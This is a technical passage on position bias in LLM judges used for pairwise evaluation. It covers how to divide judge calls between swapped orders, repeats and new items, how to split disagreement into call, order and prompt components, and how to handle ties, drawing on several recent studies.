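The reported increase was 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is exactly what a mean squared gap of 0.3 would give. This estimate ignores differences between pairs and assumes natural logarithms, so it gives only the approximate size of the effect, but that is enough to show that the increase is not evidence of leftover position bias.

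The published win rates also support this. For the 55 pairs among the first 11 models in the paper's tables, switching from swapping to one random order changed the win rates by about 1.1 percentage points on average (as a root mean square), close to what the calculation predicts once rounding is included. The changes added up to zero, so random order did not systematically help or hurt the stronger model.

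### What this means for rankings

Xu and colleagues found that AlpacaEval's ranking depends on which reference model the evaluator chooses, even when the judge sees each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4o had a slightly higher win rate than GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-3-70B (68% to 67%), but a lower one against Claude 3 Opus (68% to 72%). When the researchers used each of the 20 models in turn as the reference, only 20% of models kept the same rank throughout.

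They instead ranked the models with a Bradley-Terry tournament. This raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 81.4% to 85.4%, or from 95.0% to 96.4% when both methods corrected for response length. A version that matches models with opponents of similar strength gives almost the same results, and needs about 5 opponents instead of 19 to add a model to a leaderboard of 20.

The paper doesn't compare the tournament rankings from swapping and random order, but its win rates make the comparison possible. Ranking the models by average win rate gives almost the same order under both procedures, even though random order used only one call per pair, a quarter as many as swapping. Only Mistral Large, Llama-3-8B and Mistral Medium change places, and all three have average win rates of about 45% under either procedure.

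A tournament is a favourable case for random order, because each model's average covers 19 opponents and more than 15,000 comparisons. If an evaluator compares only two models on the same 805 instructions, the error from random order is about four times as large.

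## How should a fixed number of calls be divided between orders, repeats and items?

An item is one question with its two responses. If new items are plentiful, an evaluator estimating a win rate usually gains more precision by judging a new item in a random order than by judging an old one again in the opposite order. If no new items are left, an extra call should judge an old item in the opposite order. Repeating a call in the same order is rarely the best choice.

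### New items or both orders

Suppose an evaluator can make 1,600 calls and has at least 1,600 items. The calls could cover 800 items in both orders or 1,600 items in one random order each. Both designs give the same win rate on average, so the one with the smaller variance is better.

Let V be the variance of the order-averaged preference between items, and let G be the mean squared order gap. One random order adds G/4 to the variance of each item's result, as derived earlier. With N calls in total, the variance of the win rate is

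- 2V / N for both orders on N/2 items
- (V + G/4) / N for one random order on N items

One random order is therefore more precise when G/4 is smaller than V. Sampling noise doesn't change this rule, because it adds the same amount to both variances.

For a deterministic judge and two evenly matched models, the rule depends only on the flip rate f. An item that flips has an order gap of 1 or −1 and an average of 0.5, while any other item has a gap of 0 and an average of 0 or 1. This gives G/4 = f/4 and V = (1 − f)/4, so the break-even flip rate is 50%. The table shows the standard error of the win rate after 1,600 calls.

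| Flip rate | 800 items in both orders | 1,600 items in one random order |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.68 points | 1.25 points |
| 25% | 1.53 points | 1.25 points |
| 40% | 1.37 points | 1.25 points |
| 50% | 1.25 points | 1.25 points |
| 60% | 1.12 points | 1.25 points |
| 80% | 0.79 points | 1.25 points |

A more general version of the rule covers noisy judges and unequal models. If the order-averaged win rate is p and there are no ties, verdicts on two different items disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Swapping is better when the two orders of the same item disagree more often than that, because their errors then tend to offset each other. The break-even flip rate is 42% for a win rate of 70%, and 18% for a win rate of 90%. Flips also tend to be rarer when one model is much better, so the lower threshold does not necessarily favour swapping.

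Most flip rates in recent studies are below 50%. Zarei and colleagues tested four judges in two layouts and found rates from 24% to 53%, with only DeepSeek-V3.1 exceeding 50%, when the article came first. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), where judges compared research proposals, ten of 11 judges were consistent on 70.6% to 92.5% of comparisons, but GPT-4o was consistent on only 45.0%. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), which studies judges that compare edited images, provides an even stronger case for swapping. One judge, qwen3.5, reversed 60.9% of its verdicts after a swap but only 10.5% when the same call was repeated.

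Putting each model first on exactly half the items can strengthen the case for new items. The average order gap then cancels, so G/4 in the rule becomes a quarter of the variance of the gap. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1's gaps were almost all in the same direction. For a deterministic judge with the same pattern of flips and evenly matched models, 1,600 items split this way would give a standard error of 1.07 points, compared with 1.21 for swapping on 800 items, even though the flip rate is above 50%.

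New items also cost more than judge calls, because both models have to answer each new question. If obtaining an item costs as much as c judge calls, the break-even flip rate for a deterministic judge and evenly matched models falls to 1 / (2 + c), which is 33% when c is 1 and 25% when c is 2. When responses are long and the judge is cheap, swapping can therefore be a better use of the budget than adding items, even at ordinary flip rates.

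### When there are no new items

Many benchmarks have a fixed set of questions, and the evaluator wants the win rate on exactly that set. The table compares ways of dividing calls among 800 items when the models are evenly matched and a deterministic judge's verdict flips with the order on 40% of the items. The error is the difference between each estimate and the win rate from judging all 800 items in both orders.

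| Calls | Procedure | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | One random order for every item | 1.1 points |
| 800 | Both orders for a random half of the items | 1.4 points |
| 1,200 | One random order for every item, and the opposite order for a random half | 0.8 points |
| 1,600 | Two independent random orders for every item | 0.8 points |
| 1,600 | Both orders for every item | 0 |

With 1,600 calls, swapping is better than drawing two orders at random for each item, because random drawing would give about half the items the same order twice, and a deterministic judge would repeat its verdict on those. An evaluator with too few calls to swap every item should judge all the items once, then add the opposite order for as many randomly chosen items as the remaining calls allow. With 1,200 calls, this design is as precise as 1,600 calls in independent random orders.

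If the 800 questions are a sample from a larger population, the choice of questions adds error with either method. The total standard error would be 1.4 points with swapping and 1.6 with two random orders, a modest advantage for swapping.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues compared two ways of dividing six sampled explanations between orders. Averaging all six in one randomly chosen order gave 60.9% agreement with the human majority for GPT-4 and 55.6% for ChatGPT. Averaging three in each order gave agreement 1.6 and 3.1 percentage points higher, a difference of only one to three of the 80 questions.

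A study without a judge found a similar pattern for prompt wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, under different call budgets. Asking each question three times with the same prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of an allocation guided by a small pilot. The guided allocation spent its calls on new questions until it had used all 170 that remained after the pilot, and only then added new wordings of the prompt. At larger budgets, its error was roughly half that of a procedure that stopped once it had asked every question. In a pairwise evaluation with a moderate flip rate, calls should likewise go to new items until none remain, and then to the opposite order.

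### Ten orders or ten repeats

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* gives the most detailed comparison of balanced orders, random orders and plain repeats, but its judge scores one response at a time instead of comparing two. The judge picks a score from a rubric, which lists the possible scores with a description of each. The paper varies the order of these options because a judge may favour the first or last one.

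Six open-weight judges scored each item ten times under three procedures:

- **Balanced orders:** ten rotations of the five options, five forward and five reversed, so that every score appeared twice in each position.
- **Random orders:** ten orders drawn at random.
- **One fixed order:** the options from 1 to 5, repeated ten times.

The researchers averaged the ten scores and measured how well the averages correlated with human ratings on two datasets, one of stories and one of news summaries. Balanced and random orders did not differ detectably in ten of 12 comparisons, and the estimated difference in correlation was never larger than 0.015. The other two comparisons slightly favoured balanced orders. Balanced orders beat the fixed order in eight of 12 comparisons, by 0.018 to 0.083, and the fixed order never detectably beat them.

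The largest gains in agreement with humans from changing the order were mostly for strongly biased judges. The paper concludes that only such judges benefit, but one of the eight detectable gains was for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least position bias. Averaging different orders probably gives a finer measure of quality as well as cancelling bias. At temperature 0, repeating one order nearly always returns the same whole number, whereas changing the order can produce a mixture of 3s and 4s, whose average falls between them.

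The temperature results support this explanation. Position bias stayed flat from temperature 0 to 1.0 for all six judges. Correlation with human ratings was also mostly flat, but it rose from 0.22 to 0.31 for Qwen3.5-9B on the stories. The researchers attribute this rise to sampling and averaging, which recovered score differences hidden by the judge's single most likely answer. Averaging can therefore make scores more useful without reducing position bias.

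In the study, three balanced orders achieved 70% of the improvement in correlation that ten achieved over a single call in the fixed order, and five achieved 87%. Ten repeats of the fixed order achieved only 8%. But all these calls used temperature 0, so the repeats barely differed. The comparison shows that repeating a nearly deterministic call wastes money, but not how repeats would compare with balanced orders at temperature 1, where repeats could recover some of the finer differences in score.

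Switching from the fixed order to balanced orders also changed which of the four responses to a prompt scored highest. This happened on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the top response changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Some of these changes may come from breaking ties rather than from position bias, since responses scored in whole numbers from 1 to 5 will often tie for the top score.

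Two of the findings should carry over to pairwise judging. Using different orders helps more than repeating the same one when the judge is nearly deterministic, and exact balance matters little once each item has many random orders. The pairwise formula predicts the second result, because the order variance with ten random orders is a tenth of the variance with one.

These numbers do not apply to pairwise comparisons. Two calls cover both orders of a pair, and balancing the orders matters much more with so few calls. A fixed order is also riskier in pairwise comparisons, because an advantage for the first slot raises the win rate of whichever model is always shown there. In rubric scoring, if position raises every score by the same amount, the correlation with human ratings does not change.

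### Spending extra calls only on difficult pairs

Many pairs get the same verdict in both orders, so an evaluator can save calls by repeating only the difficult ones. Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, describe such a method from Spotify:

1. Judge the pair once in each order.
2. If one response has more wins, stop and name it the winner.
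3. If the two are level, judge the pair again in both orders, up to a maximum of 24 calls.

The method relies on the finding that, for nearly every pair, at least one of the two orders gave the same verdict in all 12 repeats. The exceptions made up between 0.7% and 6.3% of pairs, depending on the judge and dataset. The researchers suggest that a judge's verdict is stable when its position bias and its preference favor the same response, and varies when they conflict.

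Suppose the judge always picks A when A comes first, and usually but not always picks B when B comes first. The count stays level as long as the judge keeps picking B when B comes first. The first time it picks A in that order, A takes the lead, and further calls can never put B ahead. Stopping then gives the same winner as making all 24 calls.

The researchers tested three unnamed judges on search results and on preference data, at temperature 0.1. Early stopping needed 3.1 to 9.4 calls per pair on average, 81% fewer than the full 24, and was just as accurate. A second version asked the judge for its confidence and stopped sooner on pairs that looked likely to stay tied. It needed 2.4 to 4.7 calls, 87% fewer than 24, with slightly lower accuracy. Both versions were more accurate than swapping once, although part of that gain may come from naming a winner where a single swap leaves a tie.

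Early stopping is useful for labelling pairs, but it changes what a win rate means. In the running example, the judge picks A in both orders with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and B in both orders with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Every other round adds one vote for each answer, so A eventually wins 0.27 / 0.34 = 79% of the time, after an average of about six calls. An evaluator who counted these winners would report a win rate near 79% instead of the plain average of 60%.

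The method also needs some randomness in the verdicts. If a deterministic judge contradicts itself after a swap, it will do so in every round, and the pair will use up all 24 calls without a winner. A single swap would have produced the same tie with two calls.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) explores a way to avoid even the first swap on easy pairs. It trains a simple classifier on the judge's internal activations during one call to predict whether the verdict would flip in the opposite order. For the four judges in the study, the verdict from one order was less accurate on pairs that flipped, matching the reference answer on 47% to 51% of them, compared with 60% to 69% of pairs that did not flip. The approach requires access to the model's internals, so it is not available for most commercial judges.

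Any rule that uses the first result to decide whether to make a second call can bias a win rate. Suppose an evaluator accepts soft preferences above 0.8 or below 0.2 and swaps the order for the rest. In the running example, if A comes first, the evaluator accepts 0.9. If A comes second, it gets 0.3, makes the swapped call and averages the two results to 0.6. Even if a fair coin decides the first order, the expected result is 0.75, compared with 0.6 when both orders are always run. Choosing the pairs for a second call at random, as in the 1,200-call example above, avoids this bias.

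Judging every pair in both orders may not improve accuracy much. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared one order with the average of both for 18 judges on 1,850 pairs with known answers, and only one judge gained significantly after correction for multiple tests. Another, Qwen3.6, became significantly less accurate, but only because averaging needs two valid outputs and the swapped call failed on 67 pairs that it had judged correctly in the first order. An evaluator can avoid this loss by retrying failed calls, or by keeping the one valid verdict if the first order was randomized for every pair.

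### Sending repeats to the noisiest items

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) addresses a different problem, how to estimate the average score of every item accurately. Some items get nearly the same score on every call, while others get scores that vary widely. The method first calls the judge about 20 times per item to estimate the variance, then sends each further call to the item whose average is currently least certain.

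They simulated the method with 1,000 responses, which two small judges had each scored 30 times on four qualities, and measured the largest error on any item. For GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness scores, this error was 0.265 after 50,000 calls, compared with 0.413 when the same total was divided equally among the items. With 100,000 calls divided equally, the error was still 0.291.

The paper's results only partly support its claim that the method roughly halves the number of calls needed. With 50,000 calls, the method matched or beat an even division of 100,000 in four of the eight combinations of judge and quality. In the other four, its error was 6% to 22% higher. These totals work out to 50 and 100 calls per item, far more than most pairwise evaluations use.

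The method assumes that the judge's errors average out to zero on each item, but position bias violates this assumption if the order is fixed. The method could make pairwise comparisons worse, because a judge that always picks the first response has no variance between repeats. The method would treat such pairs as settled and use the remaining calls on other pairs. Counting one call in each order as a single unit would fix the bias, but a pair on which the judge always contradicts itself when the order is swapped would still look settled, with an average of 0.5.

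An evaluator who only wants the overall win rate has little reason to use this method, because it targets the worst error on any single item rather than the error in the average.

### Other judges and prompts

Position is only one source of error, and adding a second judge may help more than adding a second order. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) analyzed 350,000 scores from nine judges, each of which scored one response at a time. A single run was best at every budget Anand examined. On MT-Bench, the best division of 120 calls per evaluated system was 30 items and four judges. With 1,080 calls, it was 108 items and ten judges.

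More items could not make up for disagreement between judges. If a judge scores one system unusually high, scoring more responses does not remove that error. But in a smaller pairwise test that used both orders, the judges agreed so closely on how the systems compared that one judge was enough. This test covered only 12 systems, 24 items and four judges, but even the lower end of its uncertainty range was better than any of the single-response results.

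The pairwise test also measured the effect of order. Systems won 8.6 percentage points more often in the first slot than in the second, and the difference reached 25 points for one system. Anand compares the 8.6 points with the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published win-rate comparisons. This somewhat overstates the problem, because always putting a system first would raise its win rate only 4.3 points above its average over both orders, though that is still more than half of the median published improvement.

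Anand also found that 99.8% of his repeats were at first exact copies of earlier responses, because the service that passed his calls to the judges was returning stored responses. This made the judges look perfectly stable, although they had not judged the items again. Evaluators should check the response identifiers before interpreting agreement between repeats.

Messing's results for a safety benchmark also favour more judges over more repeats. Compared with one judge and one prompt, three judges and three prompt wordings without repeats cut the standard error by 49% and took nine times as many calls. Five wordings and eight repeats with the same three judges cut it by only another 5% and took 120 times as many calls as the single judge and prompt.

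The standard formula for a confidence interval can hide such errors. In simulations with Chatbot Arena data, Messing found that 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. The added data narrowed the interval around that judge's own average, and repeats in a fixed order have the same effect.

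*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) compares two ways to combine orders with prompt wordings when each item gets four calls. One uses two wordings in both orders, and the other uses four wordings, two in each order. Both balance the orders, so the average effect of position cancels. The four-wording design is more precise if results vary more between wordings than the order effect does. In ten tests, picking the design that looked better on development data gave accuracy within 1.8 percentage points of always using either one, so the choice made little difference.

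In that study, order affected at least one judge's verdicts far more than wording did. With six paraphrased prompts, order contributed 0.098 to the measured variation in a Qwen model's verdicts, while wording contributed 0.003. An evaluator who can make two calls per item to such a judge should use one for each order rather than test two wordings in the same order.

Judges can also be assigned in a balanced way or at random. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five judges take turns instead of drawing one at random for each response. Taking turns cancels each judge's average leniency or strictness, much as exact balance cancels the average order gap. With five calls per question on MT-Bench, it reduced the variance of a model's score by about 27% to 40% compared with random assignment. The top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 20% of simulations when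 judges took turns, 33% with random assignment and 51% with a single judge. Taking turns requires no more calls than random assignment, but neither method can remove a bias that all five judges share.

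## What do paired swapped calls show that random order hides?

Paired swapped calls can reveal that the order, rather than the responses, decided the verdict on a particular pair. A single random-order call can't reveal this, but such calls across many pairs do measure the judge's average bias towards one position. The evaluator estimates this bias by subtracting model A's win rate on the pairs where A came second from its win rate on the pairs where A came first. With two similar models and 800 pairs split evenly between the two orders, the standard error of this estimate is about 3.5 percentage points.

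### Close contests and verdicts fixed by position

A judge may pick between responses A and B at random, or it may always pick whichever comes first. In both cases, A has a 50% chance of winning a single random-order call. The table shows how additional calls distinguish the two cases.

| | Close contest | Verdict fixed by position |
|---|---|---|
| A wins when shown first | 50% | 100% |
| A wins when shown second | 50% | 0% |
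| A wins one random-order call | 50% | 50% |
| One call in each order gives different winners | 50% | 100% |
| Two calls in each order all pick the same slot | 12.5% | 100% |

One call in each order leaves doubt about whether position decided a single pair, because half of all close contests also produce different winners. Two calls in each order give stronger evidence, since all four pick the same slot in only one close contest in eight. With three calls in each order, all six pick the same slot in only one in 32. If the judge answers immediately and the provider returns log-probabilities, one call in each order is enough.

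Over many pairs, two calls in each order also measure the size of the effect. If the judge can't declare ties,

mean squared order gap = (share of opposite-order calls that disagree) − (share of identical calls that disagree)

In the running example, calls in opposite orders disagree 66% of the time. Identical calls disagree 18% of the time when A is first and 42% when A is second, for an average of 30%. The difference between 0.66 and 0.30 is 0.36, which is the square of the order gap of 0.6. Random order adds variance to each result equal to a quarter of the mean squared gap, so the same calls can also be used to estimate how much swapping would improve precision.

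The summarisation study by Zarei and colleagues includes the repeats needed for this calculation. The researchers sent identical prompts three times for 300 of their 1,200 pairs, with the summaries placed before the article. The last column shows what the formula gives for their results.

| Judge | Opposite orders disagree | Identical calls disagree | Mean squared order gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3–46.7% | 1.6% | 0.44–0.45 |
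| GPT-5-mini | 42.3–46.3% | 12.8% | 0.30–0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.0–32.7% | 4.1% | 0.27–0.29 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 20.7–26.0% | 14.9% | 0.06–0.11 |

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini had similar flip rates, but noise explains much more of GPT-5-mini's. For GPT-OSS-120b, identical calls disagreed nearly two thirds as often as swapped ones, so repeating calls would remove much of its inconsistency, but almost none of GPT-4o-mini's.

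Evaluators have no obvious shortcut for finding the pairs whose verdict depends on position. Zarei and colleagues measured how similar the two summaries in each pair were using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Average similarity was 0.876 for pairs whose verdict flipped when the order was swapped and 0.868 for the others, a negligible difference.

### Splitting disagreement into four parts

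The wording of the prompt can change a verdict too. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* therefore crosses several wordings with both orders and repeats every combination. Each call has four possible results: response 1, response 2, a tie or an invalid answer. The total disagreement is the chance that two calls give different results when the evaluator draws the wording and order of each at random. It is the sum of four components:

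- **Call:** how often identical calls disagree.
- **Order:** how much the results differ between the two orders, after averaging over wordings.
- **Prompt:** how much the results differ between wordings, after averaging over orders.
- **Interaction:** how much the effect of order differs from one wording to another.

To calculate them, let P(k,o) be the list of four probabilities for wording k and order o. P(k) is its average over orders, P(o) its average over wordings and P the average over both. If |x|² means the sum of the squares of a list, then

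- total = 1 − |P|²
- call = average of 1 − |P(k,o)|²
- order = average of |P(o) − P|²
- prompt = average of |P(k) − P|²
- interaction = average of |P(k,o) − P(k) − P(o) + P|²

With a single wording, the running example's total is 0.48, of which 0.30 comes from calls and 0.18 from order. A judge that picked A with probability 0.6 in either order would have the same total, but all of it would come from calls.

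Small samples inflate every component except the call component. Suppose two identical calls return one win for A and one for B. If the evaluator treats these shares as the true probabilities, the formula gives a 50% chance of agreement, even though the calls disagreed, because it also compares each call with itself. Counting agreement only between different calls corrects this, but requires at least two calls in every combination.

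Without the correction, the prompt component is too large by (K − 1) / (2KR) times the call component, where K is the number of wordings and R the number of repeats. The researchers checked this by giving six different labels to the same prompt, so the true prompt component was zero. With two repeats, the uncorrected estimate was 0.041 and the corrected one was −0.005. (Chance can push a corrected estimate slightly below zero.)

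They then compared four judges at temperature 1 on 50 instruction-following items, with six prompt formats, both orders and four repeats. The last column gives the chance that two calls with the same format but opposite orders disagree, calculated as the call component plus twice the sum of the order and interaction components. It also counts ties and invalid answers.

| Judge | Call | Order | Prompt | Interaction | Disagreement after a swap |
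|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.191 | 0.047 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.080 | 0.009 | −0.001 | 0.002 | 10% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.015 | 0.110 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.059 | 0.088 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 25% |

Calls accounted for 76.3% of the total disagreement for Qwen and 88.5% for GPT-OSS, while order was the largest component for Gemma and Claude Haiku. For Haiku, order's lead over calls is small enough that a different set of items could reverse it.

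Qwen and Gemma would change their verdicts after a swap at similar rates, but for different reasons. Identical calls would disagree 19% of the time for Qwen and only 1.5% for Gemma. Repeating calls within each order would therefore make Qwen's verdicts more consistent but barely change Gemma's.

Before the correction, Qwen appeared more sensitive to the prompt than Gemma, with a prompt component of 0.025 compared with 0.019. Most of Qwen's component was noise, however, and after the correction Gemma appeared more sensitive.

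These profiles depend on the items being judged. In a separate comparison with 24 wordings, Qwen's order component was 0.022 on the instruction-following items and 0.110 on JudgeBench, a set of pairs in which one response is objectively correct. GPT-OSS's order component was lower on JudgeBench, at 0.007 compared with 0.027 on the instruction-following items.

### The same flip rate can have different causes

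In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, lowering the temperature made identical calls agree more often but did not make the verdicts less dependent on order. The test used 40 items with 48 wordings, both orders and four repeats. The last column is again calculated from the components.

| Judge | Temperature | Call | Order | Prompt | Interaction | Disagreement after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
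| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 | 0.354 | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 48% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.147 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 45% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0 | 0.006 | 0.178 | 0.054 | 0.052 | 47% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1 | 0.045 | 0.058 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 20% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 0.000 | 0.063 | 0.033 | 0.031 | 19% |

Most of Qwen's disagreement at temperature 1 was noise, but almost all of it at temperature 0 came from the order. The order component more than tripled because, as in the running example, a lower temperature turns a weak preference in each order into a firm one. An evaluator who looked only at Qwen's flip rate would conclude that temperature made no difference.

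The same mechanism raised Qwen's prompt component nearly fivefold. If two wordings lead the judge to slightly favor different responses at temperature 1, they lead it to firmly opposite verdicts at temperature 0. The uncorrected estimate was 0.055 at both temperatures, so the researchers would have missed the increase without the correction. They found the increase again for both judges on 320 new items and with 24 new wordings.

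Reasoning can raise the flip rate by adding noise between calls. On 32 items, letting Gemma-4-31B reason before its verdict raised the call component from 0.013 to 0.093, while the order component fell from 0.060 to 0.048. By the calculation above, disagreement after a swap rose from 16% to 19%. An evaluator who didn't repeat calls might attribute that rise to position. The fall in the order component is too uncertain to count as an improvement, but the increase in call noise appeared again on 80 new items.

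### Same slot or same response

When the judge can declare ties, a swapped pair has more than two kinds of outcome. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, separate pairs on which the same response wins twice from those on which the same slot wins twice. They count a tie in only one order as a third kind. With these definitions,

share of calls with a winner = same response + same slot + ½ × tie in one order

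They tested three small judge models on 60 pairs of answers that met the same list of requirements in different words, so the intended verdict was a tie. Each judge was run on every pair once in each order at temperature 0.

| Judge | Same response wins twice | Same slot wins twice | Tie in one order | Tie in both orders | Calls with a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
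| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 | 26% |

With one random order per pair, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B would look almost the same, because both nearly always picked a winner. The swapped calls show that Llama's choice depended almost entirely on the answers' positions, while Qwen preferred the same answer in both orders on nearly half the pairs. Qwen's consistency was not a sign of good judgment here, because both answers met the same requirements and it must have favoured something else, such as the wording.

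A simpler control is to show the judge the same response twice. Any preference is then an error, which Usami and colleagues call "dark current", after the signal a light sensor produces in darkness. All three judges passed with ordinary text, declaring a tie in all 40 calls. Yet one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, picked the same slot twice on 58 of the 60 reworded pairs. Passing this control therefore does not rule out position bias, since a judge can evidently recognise an exact copy and still choose by position when the wording differs.

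The control is better at finding faults in the evaluation software or in how a judge handles unusual input. When both responses were empty or contained only spaces, Llama picked a winner in all 80 calls. Averaging these calls with the 40 on ordinary text would give an error rate of 67%, although the rate was 100% on blank responses and 0% on ordinary text.

Newer judges also did well with identical responses. Usami and colleagues tested four judges, each with two instructions, on 102 items from RewardBench 2, a benchmark with labelled better and worse responses. In seven of the eight combinations, the judge never picked a winner between identical responses. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, which picked a winner twice with one of the instructions. A judge that made no errors on 102 items could still have a true error rate of up to 2.9%.

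Code allows a stricter control because two programs can differ in text but give the same output. The researchers wrote 96 pairs of equivalent functions and checked that their outputs matched on every input in a fixed range. Three judges declared a tie on every pair in both orders. When one function was faulty, Qwen3.8 picked the correct one in at least 95% of calls and gpt-oss-120b always did. The functions were simple, so the result may not apply to open-ended answers, where nobody can prove that two responses are equally good.

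### What to do with contradictory verdicts

When the two orders produce different winners, the evaluator can record a tie, drop the pair, toss a coin or use soft preferences. The table applies these rules to the running example, with one call in each order. If A is the better response, the column for A's wins also shows the accuracy.

| Rule | A wins | B wins | No winner | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
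| Record a tie | 27% | 7% | 66% | 60% |
| Drop the pair | 27% | 7% | 66% | 79% |
| Toss a coin | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Average the soft preferences and pick the larger | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Recording a tie discards the judge's moderate preference for A on this pair. The overall win rate is still correct, because each tie counts as half a win. But an evaluator who needs a label gets the correct one only 27% of the time.

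Tossing a coin when the two orders disagree gives the same expected accuracy as a single random-order call. The second call only lets the evaluator know which labels came from the coin. Averaging the two soft preferences before picking a winner also uses the strength of each verdict, which, as described earlier, helps weak judges most.

Dropping contradictory pairs restricts the evaluation to pairs on which the judge was consistent, which can change the result. Suppose A wins 300 of 800 pairs in both orders, B wins 200 in both orders, and the verdicts on the other 300 conflict. A's win rate is 56% if the conflicts count as ties, worth half a win each, and 60% if the evaluator drops them.

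Dropping inconsistent pairs can also leave little data. Zarei and colleagues examined 800 sets of three summaries of the same article. In between 117 and 365 of them, depending on the judge and layout, a judge had a consistent winner for all three pairs. The preferences in these sets almost always fitted a ranking, with cycles in at most 1.7% of the sets.

The choice of rule can decide which of two prompts looks better. In another test from *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Qwen3.6-27B judged 152 JudgeBench items by a balanced vote of four calls, using two wordings in both orders. A response won if it received more votes than any other result. One set of prompts paraphrased the instructions, and the other added worked examples, which raised the order component from 0.098 to 0.167. The table shows the accuracy of the same votes under three rules.

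| Rule | Paraphrased instructions | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Votes without a winner count as failures | 50.0% | 43.7% |
| A coin decides 2–2 splits between the responses | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Drop votes without a winner | 71.0% | 72.0% |

The worked examples look clearly worse under the first rule and slightly better under the third. Most of the difference comes from 2–2 splits, which rose from 27.9% to 36.9% of votes.

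The temperature experiment produced an even larger shift. Lowering Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0 raised the share of 2–2 splits from 19.1% to 38.8%. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points when votes without a winner counted as failures, but rose by 8.0 points when a coin flip decided the splits. Changing only the tie rule moved the estimated effect of temperature by 9.84 points (95% interval 1.7 to 18.0), which is half the increase in splits because a coin flip is right half the time. Neither change in accuracy was clearly different from zero, so the evidence that the tie rule matters is stronger than the evidence that temperature affects accuracy under either rule.

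Across five rounds of data at temperature 0, all four calls picked the response shown first in 905 of the 929 splits, so the splits were rarely random. Recording them as ties would hide this bias toward the first position.

Whether a tie is better than a guess depends on what a wrong label costs. If a wrong winner costs 1 and no winner costs c, then

expected cost = P(wrong winner) + c × P(no winner)

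For Qwen, temperature 0 reduced wrong winners by 12.8 points and increased votes without a winner by 14.7 points. By this estimate, the lower temperature is better when c is below 0.87, but the data are limited and support a confident claim of benefit only for c below 0.165.

The tie rule also determines whether a single call can be more accurate than a vote. In the running example, a single random-order call picks A 60% of the time. A vote with two calls in each order picks A 43% of the time and splits evenly 47% of the time, so it is less accurate if splits count as failures. If a coin flip decides the splits, the vote picks A 67% of the time.

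On 120 new items, the balanced vote was again less accurate than one call when votes without a winner counted as failures. The researchers also used earlier measurements to choose between one call and a vote for each combination of judge, temperature and tie rule. In five combinations fixed in advance, the chosen option beat the other by 5.9 points on average. Across all eight combinations, choosing this way beat always voting by 3.4 points, but beat always making one call by only 0.9 points. One call also costs a quarter as much as a four-call vote, so the vote is hard to justify when the evaluator will discard its ties.

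### Letting the judge declare a tie

An evaluator can let the judge declare ties instead of inferring them from contradictions. Zarei and colleagues repeated their comparison with an "Equal" option. The table shows the share of pairs that flipped when the judge had to pick a winner, then the outcomes when it could also answer "Equal".

| Judge | Layout | Flips under forced choice | Opposite winners | Equal in one order | Equal in both orders | Same winner |
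|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | article first | 28.0% | 24.0% | 13.7% | 5.2% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | summaries first | 45.9% | 42.1% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | article first | 27.1% | 12.8% | 26.4% | 12.6% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | summaries first | 48.6% | 32.3% | 24.8% | 4.9% | 37.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | article first | 25.2% | 14.3% | 24.2% | 8.1% | 53.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | summaries first | 23.7% | 18.1% | 13.3% | 2.8% | 65.8% |
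| DeepSeek-V3.1 | article first | 53.2% | 69.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | summaries first | 32.7% | 30.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.2% |

The tie option reduced reversals in seven of the eight settings, but it often replaced them with a tie in one order and a winner in the other. If these mixed results also count as disagreement, total disagreement rose in six settings. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, reversals fell by 14 percentage points, but the share of pairs with the same winner in both orders fell by 25 points, from 72.9% to 48.2%.

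DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never chose "Equal", but adding that option to the prompt made it pick the first slot more often. With the article first, its reversals rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. Among calls that produced a winner under both prompts, the change in wording altered 10% to 24% of verdicts, depending on the judge and layout. Smaller differences between protocols may therefore reflect the wording more than the option to declare a tie.

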